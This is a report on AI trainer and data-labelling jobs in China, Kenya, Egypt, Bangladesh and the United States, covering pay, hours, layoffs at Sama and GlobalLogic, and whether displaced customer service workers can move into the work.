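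Forecasts of how many trainers China will need are vague. Science and Technology Daily's *未来五年，如何接住AI“新饭碗”* (2026) repeats a rule of thumb that each newly recognized occupation can provide work for hundreds of thousands of people. People also cite the number 5 million, but for at least two different things. The head of Qingdao's AI industry association told Guanhai that more than 5 million people worldwide worked as AI trainers. In the Chinese edition of Global Times, a Fudan University official used the same number for China's shortage of AI talent of every kind.

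A firmer figure comes from Jiangsu province, which has 132 annotation companies with nearly 19,000 workers, according to Jiaohuidian News's *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (2026). Jiangsu has about 6% of China's population, so if it were typical, China would have roughly 300,000 annotation workers. That fits the rule of thumb, although company headcounts probably miss many people who label data at home.

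### How a trainer corrects a support chatbot

Most of these chatbots don't learn from conversations on their own. When a customer asks a question, the software searches a structured knowledge base of product information, common questions and return policies, and a language model writes an answer from the passages it finds. Much of the trainer's job is to keep the knowledge base complete and correct.

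The work starts with the questions the bot got wrong. Suppose a driver far from home has lost a fuel card and urgently needs fuel, and the bot replies with the address of the office that issued the card. The trainer first works out why the bot gave that answer. It may have missed that the driver was in another province, or the knowledge base may have no entry for that case. She then labels the customer's intent, "replace a card", and lists what a complete answer needs, such as the documents, the nearest branch and the procedure. She writes or corrects the entry, asks the question again in several wordings, and checks that the change hasn't made any correct answers wrong.

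PetroChina, the state oil company, did this on a large scale at the call center that handles its fuel cards and household gas bills. China.com.cn's *被数字员工“抢”走30%工作量，这里的客服在忙啥？* (2026), a reprint from the trade union newspaper Workers' Daily, reports that a team analyzed 300,000 conversations, labeled them sentence by sentence and built a knowledge base for 48 types of situations. The system now answers correctly 85% of the time and does 30% of the frontline agents' work.

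The article doesn't give the size of the team or the number of agents, so any estimate of the ratio of trainers to replaced agents depends on assumptions. If labeling one conversation takes two minutes, labeling 300,000 takes 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. In a center with 500 agents, a bot that handles 30% of the workload does the work of 150. Even if labeling took three times as long and a few people stayed on to maintain the system, the bot would need far fewer people than it replaced.

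The number of trainers per bot is probably falling as well. In Huxiu's *“转人工”、“转人工”、“给我转人工！”* (2026), an article about why Chinese customers struggle to reach a human agent, a woman who installs support systems says that building a knowledge base used to take a lot of manual sorting and repeated testing. Newer language models have made this much cheaper, and a company can now buy an account from a vendor, upload its documents and have a bot running within days.

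### Support staff who became trainers

Some customer support workers have become AI trainers. JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, moved Yuchen, an agent with almost ten years' experience, into the role. He finds flaws in the bot's answers, works out their cause, and updates the content or adjusts the settings. JD.com told Science and Technology Daily that over the past two years it had created several kinds of new customer service jobs and helped "several thousand" people move into upgraded jobs.

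That is the largest number any company in this report has given for moving its own support staff, but JD.com gave no breakdown. Science and Technology Daily reports that bots handle the company's basic service, people handle complicated cases and various other posts support both. Many of the several thousand may still be talking to customers. JD.com also didn't say how many support jobs it cut or left unfilled in the same period, so there is no way to calculate a conversion rate.

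At PetroChina's center, an agent named Wang Jing feared AI would replace her. The company retrained her as a data annotator, and she now breaks down customers' conversations and teaches the system the relevant business rules. She is the only agent in the article who changed jobs this way. The others still answer calls, and one says she handles over 50 more a day than before. Both accounts come from official newspapers writing about companies that wanted to show the transition going well.

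Huxiu tells a much less happy story about a support agent it calls Hu Tu. She was pleased when her company asked her department to help train a chatbot in 2025. She entered product information, common questions and service scripts, and helped engineers turn her work into a step-by-step procedure. The bot took over returns, delivery queries and address changes. Some time later the company cut her team from 14 people to 8.

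The remaining eight got harder cases, because customers reached them only after struggling to get past the bot. Hu also has to turn each case the bot couldn't solve into new training material. She had seen AI training as a possible new career, but concluded that it mostly meant "distilling yourself" until nobody needed you. She does much of a trainer's work, but as an extra duty in a shrinking job. Huxiu also mentions an agent who compiled ten years of experience into a knowledge base and received a dismissal notice the day after the bot launched.

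These workers resemble the Philippine writer whose corrections trained the system that replaced her. Huxiu also reports that companies more often shrink their teams by not hiring, as in the United States, while moving some agents into AI training, quality checks or difficult cases.

Vacancies show the same imbalance. Huxiu cites figures from the recruitment site Zhaopin showing that hiring demand for customer service fell by 23% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Han cites another Zhaopin report, in which demand for data annotators and AI trainers rose by 30.3% in the first half of the year. The rise is unlikely to offset the fall because customer service starts from a much larger base. Huang reports in *这两类电商岗位正在被AI加速取代* that it still had the most vacancies of any e-commerce job category. If there were 20 support vacancies for every trainer vacancy (the true ratio is unpublished),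 these rates would add about 1.5 trainer vacancies for every 23 support vacancies lost.

### Who works in the annotation bases

Outside customer service, the occupation grew through annotation centers, often in places where wages and rents are low. Gong's employer was in his home city of Tongren, so he could return from a construction site in another province. In 2022 the technology company Baidu and a district of Lishui, a small city in Zhejiang, agreed to build a base that later employed more than 500 people, according to Global Times' *New jobs are borne out of new techs*. One annotator there, in his twenties, had learned to label three-dimensional data within a year.

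Few of the workers in such centers have permanent jobs. One company in Qingdao and nearby Rizhao told Guanhai in 2024 that it had about 200 full-time annotators and 800 active part-timers. People working at home do much of the newer work. An executive in Nanjing told Jiaohuidian News that annotation had moved to smaller cities and that teams of stay-at-home mothers and university students now do some of it.

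JD.com itself recruits this way. In the city of Suqian, more than ten mothers and grandmothers who meet at a neighborhood craft workshop collected data for the company, as Xinhua Daily reports in *AI助力家门口灵活就业* (2026). Their pay depended on how many usable hours they recorded and on the quality. One woman's first payment was 6,701 yuan and another's was 3,678. So JD.com presents AI training as a future for its support agents, but it also gives data work to people who were never its agents. The women in Suqian may benefit, since they can earn money close to home.

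Basic annotators in Jiangsu earn 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, or about 700 to 920 yuan a week ($100 to $130 at seven yuan to the dollar). Zhang Zhishuo, who draws boxes around cars and pedestrians in laser scans in the city of Xuzhou, earns between a few hundredths of a yuan and a little over a tenth per box. At a tenth of a yuan per box, he would have to draw 35,000 boxes to earn 3,500 yuan in a month, or one every 18 seconds over 22 eight-hour days.

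Job advertisements suggest better pay. The average for annotators and AI trainers was 6,479 yuan a month in Zhaopin's 2025 report, and Huawei has offered 20,000 to 40,000 in Hangzhou. But that average covers jobs as different as Zhang's and Lu's, and Jiaohuidian News reports that pay ranges from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan a month.

### Basic annotation since 2025

Models now do much of the labeling that workers in these centers used to do. An annotator used to spend five minutes on an image, but now software draws the boxes and a person spends one minute correcting them. Companies would have to order five times as many labeled images to keep the same number of annotators busy. Sun Chao, who runs a data company in Xuzhou, told Jiaohuidian News that automatic labeling can replace about 85% of the labor in well-established fields such as driver assistance and factory inspection. If so, orders in those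 fields would have to grow almost sevenfold to keep the same number of annotators busy.

At least some companies have seen orders fall instead. Another Xuzhou firm, founded in 2025, had more than 100 employees and monthly revenue above a million yuan at its peak. By September 2026 it had just over 20 full-time staff, monthly revenue of just over 100,000 yuan, and kept annotation only as a sideline. Prices have dropped too. The Nanjing executive said that in 2016 a worker could earn more than ten yuan for labeling one item, and that clients now seldom pay that much in total for an item.

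The rise in vacancies is consistent with this because Zhaopin counts annotators and AI trainers together. Employers can advertise for more specialists while they let basic annotators go. American vendors are making the same shift. At a robotics company in Jiangsu, computing graduates do the relatively basic work, and more senior annotators need a master's degree. A project to label engineering drawings paid 100 yuan per item, but people without the right training couldn't label even one.

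The government is still expanding the industry. In September 2026 it named 32 more cities as pilots for data annotation, including Nanjing, Wuhan and Xiamen. Those three are large, well-off cities with many universities, unlike Tongren. Many of the new pilot cities say they want to develop annotation talent. Chen Jun, who leads Jiangsu's digitalization association, told Jiaohuidian News that the industry was moving away from labor-intensive work. Pilot status may therefore bring more revenue without bringing back the simple jobs.

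Robotics could create some new jobs. Wang Jin, a computer science dean at Nantong University, cites estimates that a capable robot needs about ten million hours of high-quality interaction data, and that only a few hundred thousand hours recorded on real robots exist worldwide. If each usable hour took four hours of labor, ten million hours would employ only 20,000 people for one year. Competing developers might each collect their own data, which would multiply that number, and labeling the recordings would add more work.

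### What a certificate proves

In Shanghai, the AI industry association runs the exams for levels 5, 4 and 3 and issues the certificates, according to its 2026 notice to applicants. Candidates must be at least 16, and schools and training centers can register their students as a group. Shanghai, Hubei and Beijing have added AI occupations or skills to their publicly supported training this year. The labor ministry also promotes AI trainers from Shanghai's Xuhui district as a "labor brand", a program that combines training, job placement and certification, Yicai Global reports in *China Expands New Labor Brands Like AI Trainers to Boost Youth Employment*. As the title indicates, the program is mainly for young people, not displaced support agents.

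A certificate shows that its holder passed an exam at a certain level, not that she has worked as a trainer or that anyone is hiring. The number of certificates, like Alibaba's 200,000 trainees, is little evidence of how many jobs exist. The employers who spoke to Jiaohuidian News about recruiting wanted degrees and knowledge of a particular industry, and none mentioned a certificate.

The lower-level skills are also losing value fastest. Guangdong province has a separate certificate in data annotation, and its labor department's *人工智能数据标注专项职业能力考核规范* sets out the exam. Written questions cover computers, networks, statistics and annotation. In the practical part, candidates sort pictures of faces and draw boxes around pedestrians and license plates. A support agent could probably prepare for this exam in a short course, but models now draw most such boxes.

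## Data workers in Kenya, Egypt and Bangladesh

Records that follow displaced service workers rarely show data work, so another way to test the claim is to ask current data workers about their earlier jobs. Three recent field studies of low-paid data workers don't report how many participants came from customer service, but they do show who takes the work and what a displaced call center agent could expect from it.

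Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed people in Egypt who do small paid tasks on online platforms (*Data Work in Egypt*, 2025). Wilson, Mair and colleagues sent data workers in Kenya a ten-question form as part of a wider study of how AI's demand for data affects society and the environment (*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, 2026). Rahman and Sultana interviewed online freelancers in Bangladesh and sat in on training classes (*'Ghostcrafting AI'*, 2025). They also wrote the review of 143 studies of digital labor.

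| | Egypt | Kenya | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2024 survey, 2025 focus groups | December 2025 | 2024–2025 |
| Participants | 639 complete responses | 134 | 34, of whom 15 did annotation |
| Hours a week | 12.3 | about 39 (estimate) | not published |
| Pay a week | about $14 | about $50 before tax (estimate) | not published |
| Education | 60% have a science or technical degree | not asked | 8 of 34 have a degree |
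| Earlier jobs | asked, but not published | not asked | three life stories |

The Kenyan estimates use the midpoint of the band each worker ticked, so a worker who reported $200 to $300 a month counts as earning $250.

### Egypt: fair hourly pay for very few hours

Raymond and colleagues posted their questionnaire, in Arabic, as a task on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker. About three quarters of respondents were men, and about three quarters were aged 18 to 34. They earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the Egyptian average of $1.01. But they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, so they made about $59 a month, compared with a minimum wage of $147.

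At 40 hours a week, the same rate would bring in about $211 a month, more than the average Egyptian salary of $195. Some people work short hours by choice, since nearly half have another job, usually a full-time one. Others seem to want more work than they can get. Half of the women and 38% of the men look for new tasks more than once a day, and workers complained that tasks arrive unreliably.

Few people earn the average. Almost half of respondents made less than $30 in the previous month, and about 4% made more than $300. Raymond and colleagues also measured how much each person's earnings varied over three months, counting a month without earnings as zero. In the largest group, the variation was greater than the person's average monthly income. Such irregular earnings would make it hard for someone replacing a call center salary to plan.

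Payment can also take months. One worker did rating tasks for Microsoft through Clickworker, which held the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. The worker then had to wait until the start of the next month to transfer it to a card. In all, 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt.

A formally employed call center agent in Egypt is entitled to at least the minimum wage, but the country's 2025 labor law does not cover platform workers. An agent who moved from a minimum-wage job to average platform earnings would lose about 60% of her income. The gap was probably somewhat smaller, because the earnings date from 2024 and the wage figures appear to be from 2025. But many agents earn more than the minimum, and they would lose more.

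Raymond and colleagues briefly mention that companies, call centers and startups recruit some data workers, while most find work through platforms. Some Egyptian call centers therefore seem to sell data work, as TaskUs does. The survey could not show whether their agents move into that work, because it reached only people on the two platforms.

The questionnaire had 19 questions about employment and professional history, so answers about earlier jobs probably exist, but the published report covers only respondents' current situation. Although most respondents have degrees, only 81 of 666 had another job that employers usually consider highly skilled. The typical respondent looks more like an underemployed graduate than a displaced service worker.

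Some of these graduates think a degree hurts their chances on the platforms, and one focus group participant wondered whether to leave an engineering degree off a profile. American and Chinese vendors are increasingly hiring people for their degrees, but platforms that pay per small task are evidently not doing the same. The report counts watching videos and subscribing to channels as data work, so some of the $59 a month comes from tasks that have little to do with training AI.

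### Bangladesh: paying for a way in

Rahman and Sultana's participants had much less schooling. Twenty-six of the 34 had no university degree, and nine of those had only primary education. The researchers found many participants through training centers and watched 18 classes there, each lasting three to four hours. Most participants combined several kinds of online work, such as annotation, data entry, graphic design and web development.

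The centers, some of which run government or charity programs, teach office software, design and how to deal with clients. A few are frauds, and five participants had fallen for training scams. Habib, who now runs a center, moved to Dhaka for a six-month course, and the center vanished while he was home for a holiday.

Trainers also teach people how to get past the platforms' entry checks. One trainer told a student who was under 18 to open an account with an adult's identity card, and he used his older brother's. Another student kept getting rejected as a logo designer until his trainer suggested listing a rarer skill. Some workers pose as Americans because clients pay Americans more. One participant used a friend's computer, phone number and bank account in the United States and earned far more than he could have with a Bangladeshi profile. The main obstacle for these workers is getting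 an account that leads to paid work, and a government course in annotation would not remove it.

Call center experience might also help workers communicate with clients. Trainers told students that this skill mattered most, and six participants said they had lost work because of language barriers. An agent who has spent years talking to foreign customers in English should have an advantage, but mainly as a freelancer who negotiates with clients, since annotators who take tasks from a queue may never speak to one.

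The study tells three life stories in detail but has no table of earnings or earlier jobs. Habib came to online work from college and Shamim from an unfinished computer science degree. Abdullah, 29, came from a service job in a clothing store that paid 12,000 taka a month (about $100). He quit because he saw no future there, then spent a year in training, partly on money borrowed from his family.

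For three years Abdullah has rented a desk at the training center, where he spends up to eight hours a day on annotation, data entry and design. He earns so little from this that he also works part-time at a fuel station for about $90 a month. His move is close to the one in the claim, except that he chose it, and he now depends on another service job that pays almost as much as his first.

Habib has done better, partly by teaching. He estimates that newcomers struggle for five or six years and most quit before that. Shamim, who has worked online for several years, says image labeling pays little and would recommend it to students or housewives as a part-time job. One participant said clients were already replacing freelancers with automated tools.

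### Kenya: full working weeks

Wilson and colleagues' questionnaire covers only Kenya, although the rest of their paper uses worldwide data. They sent it through a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective, and one of the paper's authors belongs to such a collective. People who join a collective may have more experience and more complaints than other data workers. Nearly two thirds of respondents had done data work for at least four years.

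Data work is the main job for most of these workers. Just over half work more than 40 hours a week, yet 62 of the 134 earn less than $200 a month, and only one earns more than $500. The Kenyan average is $540. Dividing estimated average pay by estimated average hours gives about $1.27 an hour before tax, almost the same as in Egypt. Kenyan workers earn more per week than Egyptian workers because they work about three times as many hours.

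When Wilson and colleagues asked what type of data work people typically do, one respondent typed "customer service" into the space for other answers. The researchers left this out of the analysis, along with other single answers such as "3D". The answer describes current work, so it doesn't show that this person had moved out of customer service. The respondent's employer may sell both customer service and data work, or the respondent may think of support chats as data work. The form had no question about earlier jobs or education.

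At least one Kenyan moved from customer service to AI training. An article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes Richard Mathenge, co-founder of the workers' group Techworkers Community Africa, as a former customer service representative whose past employers include Teleperformance. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz wrote in 2023 that Mathenge had spent years in customer service in Nairobi before he joined a project for OpenAI in 2021, where he led a team labeling explicit text. Mathenge thought the job had a future, but the project ended early the next year.

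Nobody has a reliable count of data-labeling jobs in Kenya. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.9 million Kenyans in digital labor, including about 1.2 million gig workers, but that group is much broader than data labelers.

### Sama and its largest client

The vendor on the OpenAI project was Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi. Criddle and Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times that Meta had hired Sama in 2017 to label data and train AI, and that about 1,500 people worked on the contract. Within two years, the Nairobi office was also moderating material on Meta's platforms that included beheadings and child abuse.

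In late 2021, OpenAI signed contracts with Sama for labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which it needed to build a filter that would keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers. TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs.

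The lowest rate, about $59 for a 45-hour week, was below the legal minimum of $1.52 an hour for receptionists in Nairobi, the closest comparison with a job answering phones. None of the field studies records what local call centers pay.

Sama ended the OpenAI work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. TIME reported that most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to other projects that paid less, and that some lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama gave up content moderation to concentrate on labeling, and cut about 200 jobs. Several of those workers had come to Kenya from other countries and also lost their work permits.

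Labeling was no safer for the people who stayed. On April 16, 2026, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama had tried unsuccessfully to keep the work. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* describes the contract as content and data annotation, and reports that Sama expected the cuts to take effect the same month. The loss of the contract ended more than five times as many jobs as the closure of the moderation business.

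Accounts differ on why Meta left. Sama's country head said only that changes to client programs are standard in the industry. HapaKenya (2026) links the timing to former workers' lawsuits against Sama and Meta in Kenya, and to pressure from regulators. Tech-ish asks whether the work went to software, another vendor or another country, and notes that Meta's moderation work had reportedly moved to Accra, Ghana, through Teleperformance. If the labeling also went abroad, the jobs still exist, but Sama's former staff in Nairobi can't easily move to take them.

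TaskUs would normally try to move people from a lost contract to one of its roughly 200 other clients, but Sama had no other client large enough to take on 1,100 people. Kenyan law did entitle Sama's employees to severance of at least 15 days' pay for each full year of service, or roughly $110 per year worked for someone on the average pay in Wilson and colleagues' survey.

TIME (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating by November 2026. That month, more than 100 former workers were demanding accountability for what they call exploitative conditions, according to *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa). If Sama has little money left, the workers may have to seek redress from Meta. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a dispute over who is accountable.

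Sama had predicted that data labelers would move up to correcting model output. Any of its annotators who make that move will now have to do so at another company. The 1,108 people Sama laid off in April are themselves displaced workers, and some may well be applying for call center jobs.

### When Remotasks left Kenya

Scale AI's platform Remotasks, which also employed freelancers in the Philippines, stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024. The news site Rest of World reported that workers got little notice and that Scale AI cut off other countries around the same time without explaining why.

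Remotasks workers were freelancers, so Scale AI did not have to issue redundancy notices or pay severance, and there is no official number of people who lost their income. Employment records would show 1,108 lost data jobs at Sama and none at Remotasks. The freelancers would also find it hard to use their experience elsewhere, since a rating earned on one platform counts for little on another.

### The case for the work

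The best argument for these jobs is that many people who take them have few alternatives. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34. In Egypt, 83% of respondents said they worked on platforms mainly because they needed the money, and three quarters relied on this income to pay their bills. In Bangladesh, online work has some prestige in poor communities, and Shamim values not depending on a local job market where family connections often decide who gets hired.

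Sama made the strongest claims of this kind. It said its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years and that it wanted them to move on to other jobs within two. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) asks whether that happened and complains that nobody examined what would happen to the workers if a client left. The IFC is the World Bank's arm for investing in private companies.

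The two claims can both be true only if most workers kept earning more after they left Sama, because someone who leaves after two years spends the other two years elsewhere. The fourfold figure also depends on how little people earned at the start. Someone who earned $40 a month could quadruple her income and still make only $160, less than the average data worker in the Kenyan survey. That is a real gain for a person who has never had a formal job, but the same data job might be a pay cut for a call center agent who already has a salary.

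According to Tech-ish, Sama also said its staff had living wages, full medical cover and on-site counseling. If so, they had benefits that a freelancer in Cairo or Dhaka does not get.

### The case against it

The most serious objection to this work is the graphic material. In the Kenyan survey, 89 of 134 respondents had seen violence, abuse or similar content at work, 60 of them every day. Call center agents deal with angry customers, but they don't usually have to read descriptions of child abuse. Wilson and colleagues found no link between exposure to graphic content and pay, even among people with similar hours and experience.

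Workers also put in unpaid time. In Bangladesh, 17 participants described constant pressure to be available. Sellers learn to answer clients within an hour and always send the last message in a conversation. One saw his ranking drop after a family holiday. Many platforms keep 20% of each payment, and workers also pay currency and transfer charges. Some try to avoid the platform's fee by hiding a phone number in a message or screenshot, but they could lose their accounts for it.

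Workers can lose their jobs when a platform closes their accounts. Twelve of the 34 Bangladeshi participants said that automated systems had penalized or banned them without adequate explanation or human review. The platform's software penalized one of them for uploading files with offensive phrases, which he was using to test a chatbot that had to recognize offensive language. Another lost his account and $45 for completing a university assignment that the platform had allowed a client to post.

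Complaining as a group can be risky too. An Egyptian worker recalled that people who protested together about a cut in pay rates were banned. Bangladeshi workers who want to leave for a better client may find it hard to prove what they have done. Fourteen participants reported that clients had restricted them from showing or even mentioning their finished work, and eight had been threatened with legal action for putting it in their portfolios.

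## US contract raters: pay, hours and prospects

Many data workers in Kenya or Bangladesh would otherwise have no formal job, while those in the United States would more often have another service job. Government statistics record what those service jobs pay, so a customer service representative's pay can be compared with a rater's.

The most detailed account of American raters' pay is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity. The union organizes employees and contractors of Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group that studies contract work in the technology industry. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

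### What a week of rating pays

The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. A rater with both would earn $435 a week, or $22,620 over 52 paid weeks, but the person with the median wage may not have the median hours. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. Four weeks without work would cut the annual figure to $20,880.

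Many raters also wait for work. Two thirds (66%) spend at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spend more than eight. Only 30% said they are paid when no tasks are available. For someone who waits unpaid, the same $435 has to cover more hours:

- with three hours of waiting, $435 / 32 = $13.59 an hour
- with eight hours of waiting, $435 / 37 = $11.76 an hour

The second figure is well above the federal minimum wage of $7.25 but below Missouri's 2025 minimum of $13.75. Kirn Gill II, a Missouri resident who rates Google search results for Telus, earns $14 an hour. Only 22 respondents had worked out their hourly pay with waiting time included, and 73% of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

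Neither calculation includes the qualifying tests that 53% take without pay, or tasks that expire before the worker finishes. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, described a project that gave workers two hours to make a model misbehave and paid nothing to those who failed.

Only 23% of respondents had health insurance from their employer. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

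The $15 median covers three groups of workers. Full-time employees (36% of the sample) earned a median of $21.00 an hour, part-time employees (45%) earned $14.60, and independent contractors (the rest) earned $20.50. Contractors have no right to a minimum wage or overtime, and they pay the employer's share of payroll tax themselves, about $1.45 an hour at their median wage.

### How far the survey can be trusted

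AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with complaints had more reason to answer, and both organizations campaign for better conditions, so the percentages can't be generalized to all American data workers. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, and some results come from far fewer people, such as the contractors' median wage, which is based on 21 answers. The write-up is also careless in places, giving the share of contractors as 19% in one passage and 23% in another.

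The survey may be biased in both directions. People who passed an unpaid test, got no work and gave up were unlikely to see the questionnaire. But the survey almost certainly also misses most of the best-paid trainers. In Deel's payroll data, which cover trainers worldwide but mostly Americans, at least a quarter earn $50 an hour or more.

*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that generalist raters at GlobalLogic start at $16 an hour, which is consistent with the lower end of the survey. The survey is therefore a fair guide to pay for generalist rating but a poor one for expert grading.

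### Compared with customer service

The median customer service representative earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and most work full time. A 40-hour week at that wage pays $861, about twice the $435 in the survey. A representative who worked 29 hours would still earn $624, so the difference in hours accounts for slightly more of the gap than the difference in wages.

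The hourly gap is large too. O*NET's *National Wages*, which uses the same official data, shows that a tenth of customer service representatives earn $15.27 an hour or less, so a rater on the survey's median wage earns less per hour than about nine in ten of them.

Official wage figures don't cover benefits. TechEquity's *Inside Tech's Shadow Workforce* (2024) cites government data showing that benefits make up 29.4% of private employers' total compensation spending. That means benefits add about 42% to base pay (29.4 / 70.6), not the roughly 30% TechEquity reports. Customer service representatives probably get less than the average, and the benefits total includes payroll taxes that a rater's employer also pays. Health insurance is the clearest potential loss, since more than three quarters of the raters surveyed did not get it through work.

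Full-time employees in the survey, however, earn $21.00 an hour, almost the same as a representative's $21.53, so a representative who found one of those jobs would be making a sideways move. Someone who could get only part-time hours would be taking a large step down.

However, a displaced customer service representative may not be able to get her old wage anywhere. The number of full-time customer service representatives fell from 2,157,000 in 2023 to 1,928,000 in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Employed full time*. For someone who can't find another such job, $435 a week from rating may be the better of two poor options. Rating can also supplement other pay, and 55% of respondents had at least one other job.

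### Why people want the work

Respondents valued working from home and choosing their hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. Thirty-four percent reported a disability. One rater on Google projects used to work on a campus but decided it was too risky after she caught COVID three times, with worse long-term symptoms each time. A Telus worker in Pennsylvania rates content while her daughter plays and naps, because the family can't afford childcare.

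A customer service job paying $861 a week may not be a realistic alternative for these two workers. If it required fixed hours at a desk, one would risk her health and the other would have to spend much of the extra money on childcare. But a call center agent who has worked fixed shifts without difficulty would gain less from the flexibility of rating work.

The job may appeal to disabled workers, but only three of the 42 people who answered a question about accommodations, such as adjusted hours or equipment, had one from their vendor.

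The work can also harm raters' health. Seventy percent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive material, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. One Telus worker feared that opting out of violent videos would leave them with no tasks.

### Earlier careers and promotion

AWU-CWA and TechEquity published no figures on respondents' earlier jobs, so the survey doesn't show what share came from customer service. Careers mentioned in the interviews include nonprofit fundraising, support for crime victims and scientific research. One AI trainer had a master's degree and 15 years of fundraising experience, and had moved in with her parents after a neck injury. Ricardo Levario, whom Fraizer interviewed, had spent almost a decade in elementary schools when a recruiter looking for teachers contacted him.

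Respondents in the report said they were training AI to perform tasks including customer service, editing, software development and recruitment. Just over half (52%) believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

Raters have few ways to move up. Most of those interviewed said it was unclear how to advance, and a worker with a PhD recalled that people who had been promised raises were the first to lose their jobs. Confidentiality agreements make it hard to describe the work on a résumé. Contractors at one staffing firm also lost free access to online courses. Permanent jobs at the client are uncommon. In TechEquity's 2022 research on tech contract workers of all kinds, more than 77% had not moved into direct employment.

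The median rater surveyed had been with the same employer for a year. Call center jobs are also short, with a median of less than a year in American survey data from before chatbots. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the raters were still in their jobs. A year in a call center may also help more with the next job application, because the applicant is free to describe the work.

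### GlobalLogic's pay tiers

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese industrial company Hitachi, supplies raters for Google's AI products, including the Gemini assistant. Levario was one of its first 25 "super raters" in May 2023. By that summer the company was hiring up to 20 people a week and using staffing agencies to find more. In early 2025 it had about 1,800 raters.

Super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, but Fraizer reports that they do the same kind of work as generalists. The GlobalLogic figures below come from a worker-run survey in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*. The weekly amounts assume 40 paid hours except in the first row.

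| Group | Hourly pay | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| All data workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey (median) | $15.00 | $435 (29 hours) |
| Generalist raters at GlobalLogic (average) | $17.47 | $699 |
| Super raters at GlobalLogic (average) | $21.85 | $874 |
| Customer service representatives (lowest tenth earn this or less) | $15.27 | $611 |
| Customer service representatives (median) | $21.53 | $861 |

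A super rater with an advanced degree thus earns about the same as a customer service representative, whose job typically requires a high school diploma. If a vendor can hire teachers and scientists at $20 an hour, it has little reason to choose a displaced representative without a degree for the same pay. The generalist jobs may be easier to get, but they pay 19% less per hour than the median in customer service.

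Pay for super raters also seems to have fallen. Some who joined in 2023 started at $28 to $32 an hour, and by 2025 the highest rate in the survey was $30. Of the workers who had been promoted, 70.2% received no raise.

Benefits depend on who the legal employer is. Permanent employees get paid vacation, holidays and sick leave. Temporary employees get only sick leave, and agency contractors get none of these unless local law requires it. According to the union's letter, such workers lost six days' pay in six weeks around Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year. For a generalist working eight-hour days, that is about $840, or a fifth of her normal pay for the period.

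### The firings and the union

In January 2025 Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal chat channels to send colleagues a pay survey. About two weeks later the company banned those channels during working hours. In a recording of a staff meeting, a manager encouraged people to "share memes" but said that money and days off were for one-on-one conversations. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi and lost his job within days.

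Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, describes the case the union then took to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to organize. US law lets employees discuss their pay even if they have no union. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment to Eidelson and declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said "these individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet." It also said it chooses its suppliers carefully, wants their staff to be treated fairly and checks whether they follow its code of conduct.

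The company also laid off hundreds of raters in the first months of 2025, and by May about 1,400 of the 1,800 remained. Rachael Sawyer, who worked there through a subcontractor, said people learned they had been laid off when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning. In September GlobalLogic fired almost 250 more, after several workers complained about differences in pay, according to AFP (2025). If nobody else joined or left, about 1,150 raters remained, 36% fewer than at the start of the year.

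The timing of the September firings doesn't prove that they were retaliation. Several of the almost 250 people who lost their jobs had complained, but most may have had no part in the dispute. A cut in Google's orders would also explain the number of firings. Either explanation is discouraging for a displaced service worker considering this job, because raters lost their income at short notice in both rounds of cuts.

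### Where the dispute stood in 2026

The labor board has not settled the matter. The union filed a charge over a firing in May 2025, and the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) case page still listed it as open in April 2026. An individual filed another charge in December 2025, alleging coercive rules and retaliation. The NLRB's page for that case, *Global Logic Inc* (2025), still listed it as open in late November 2026 and showed no document after the charge itself. The page doesn't list every step, but a fired rater waiting for a decision would have gone almost a year without one. The charges are only allegations, and GlobalLogic may still win.

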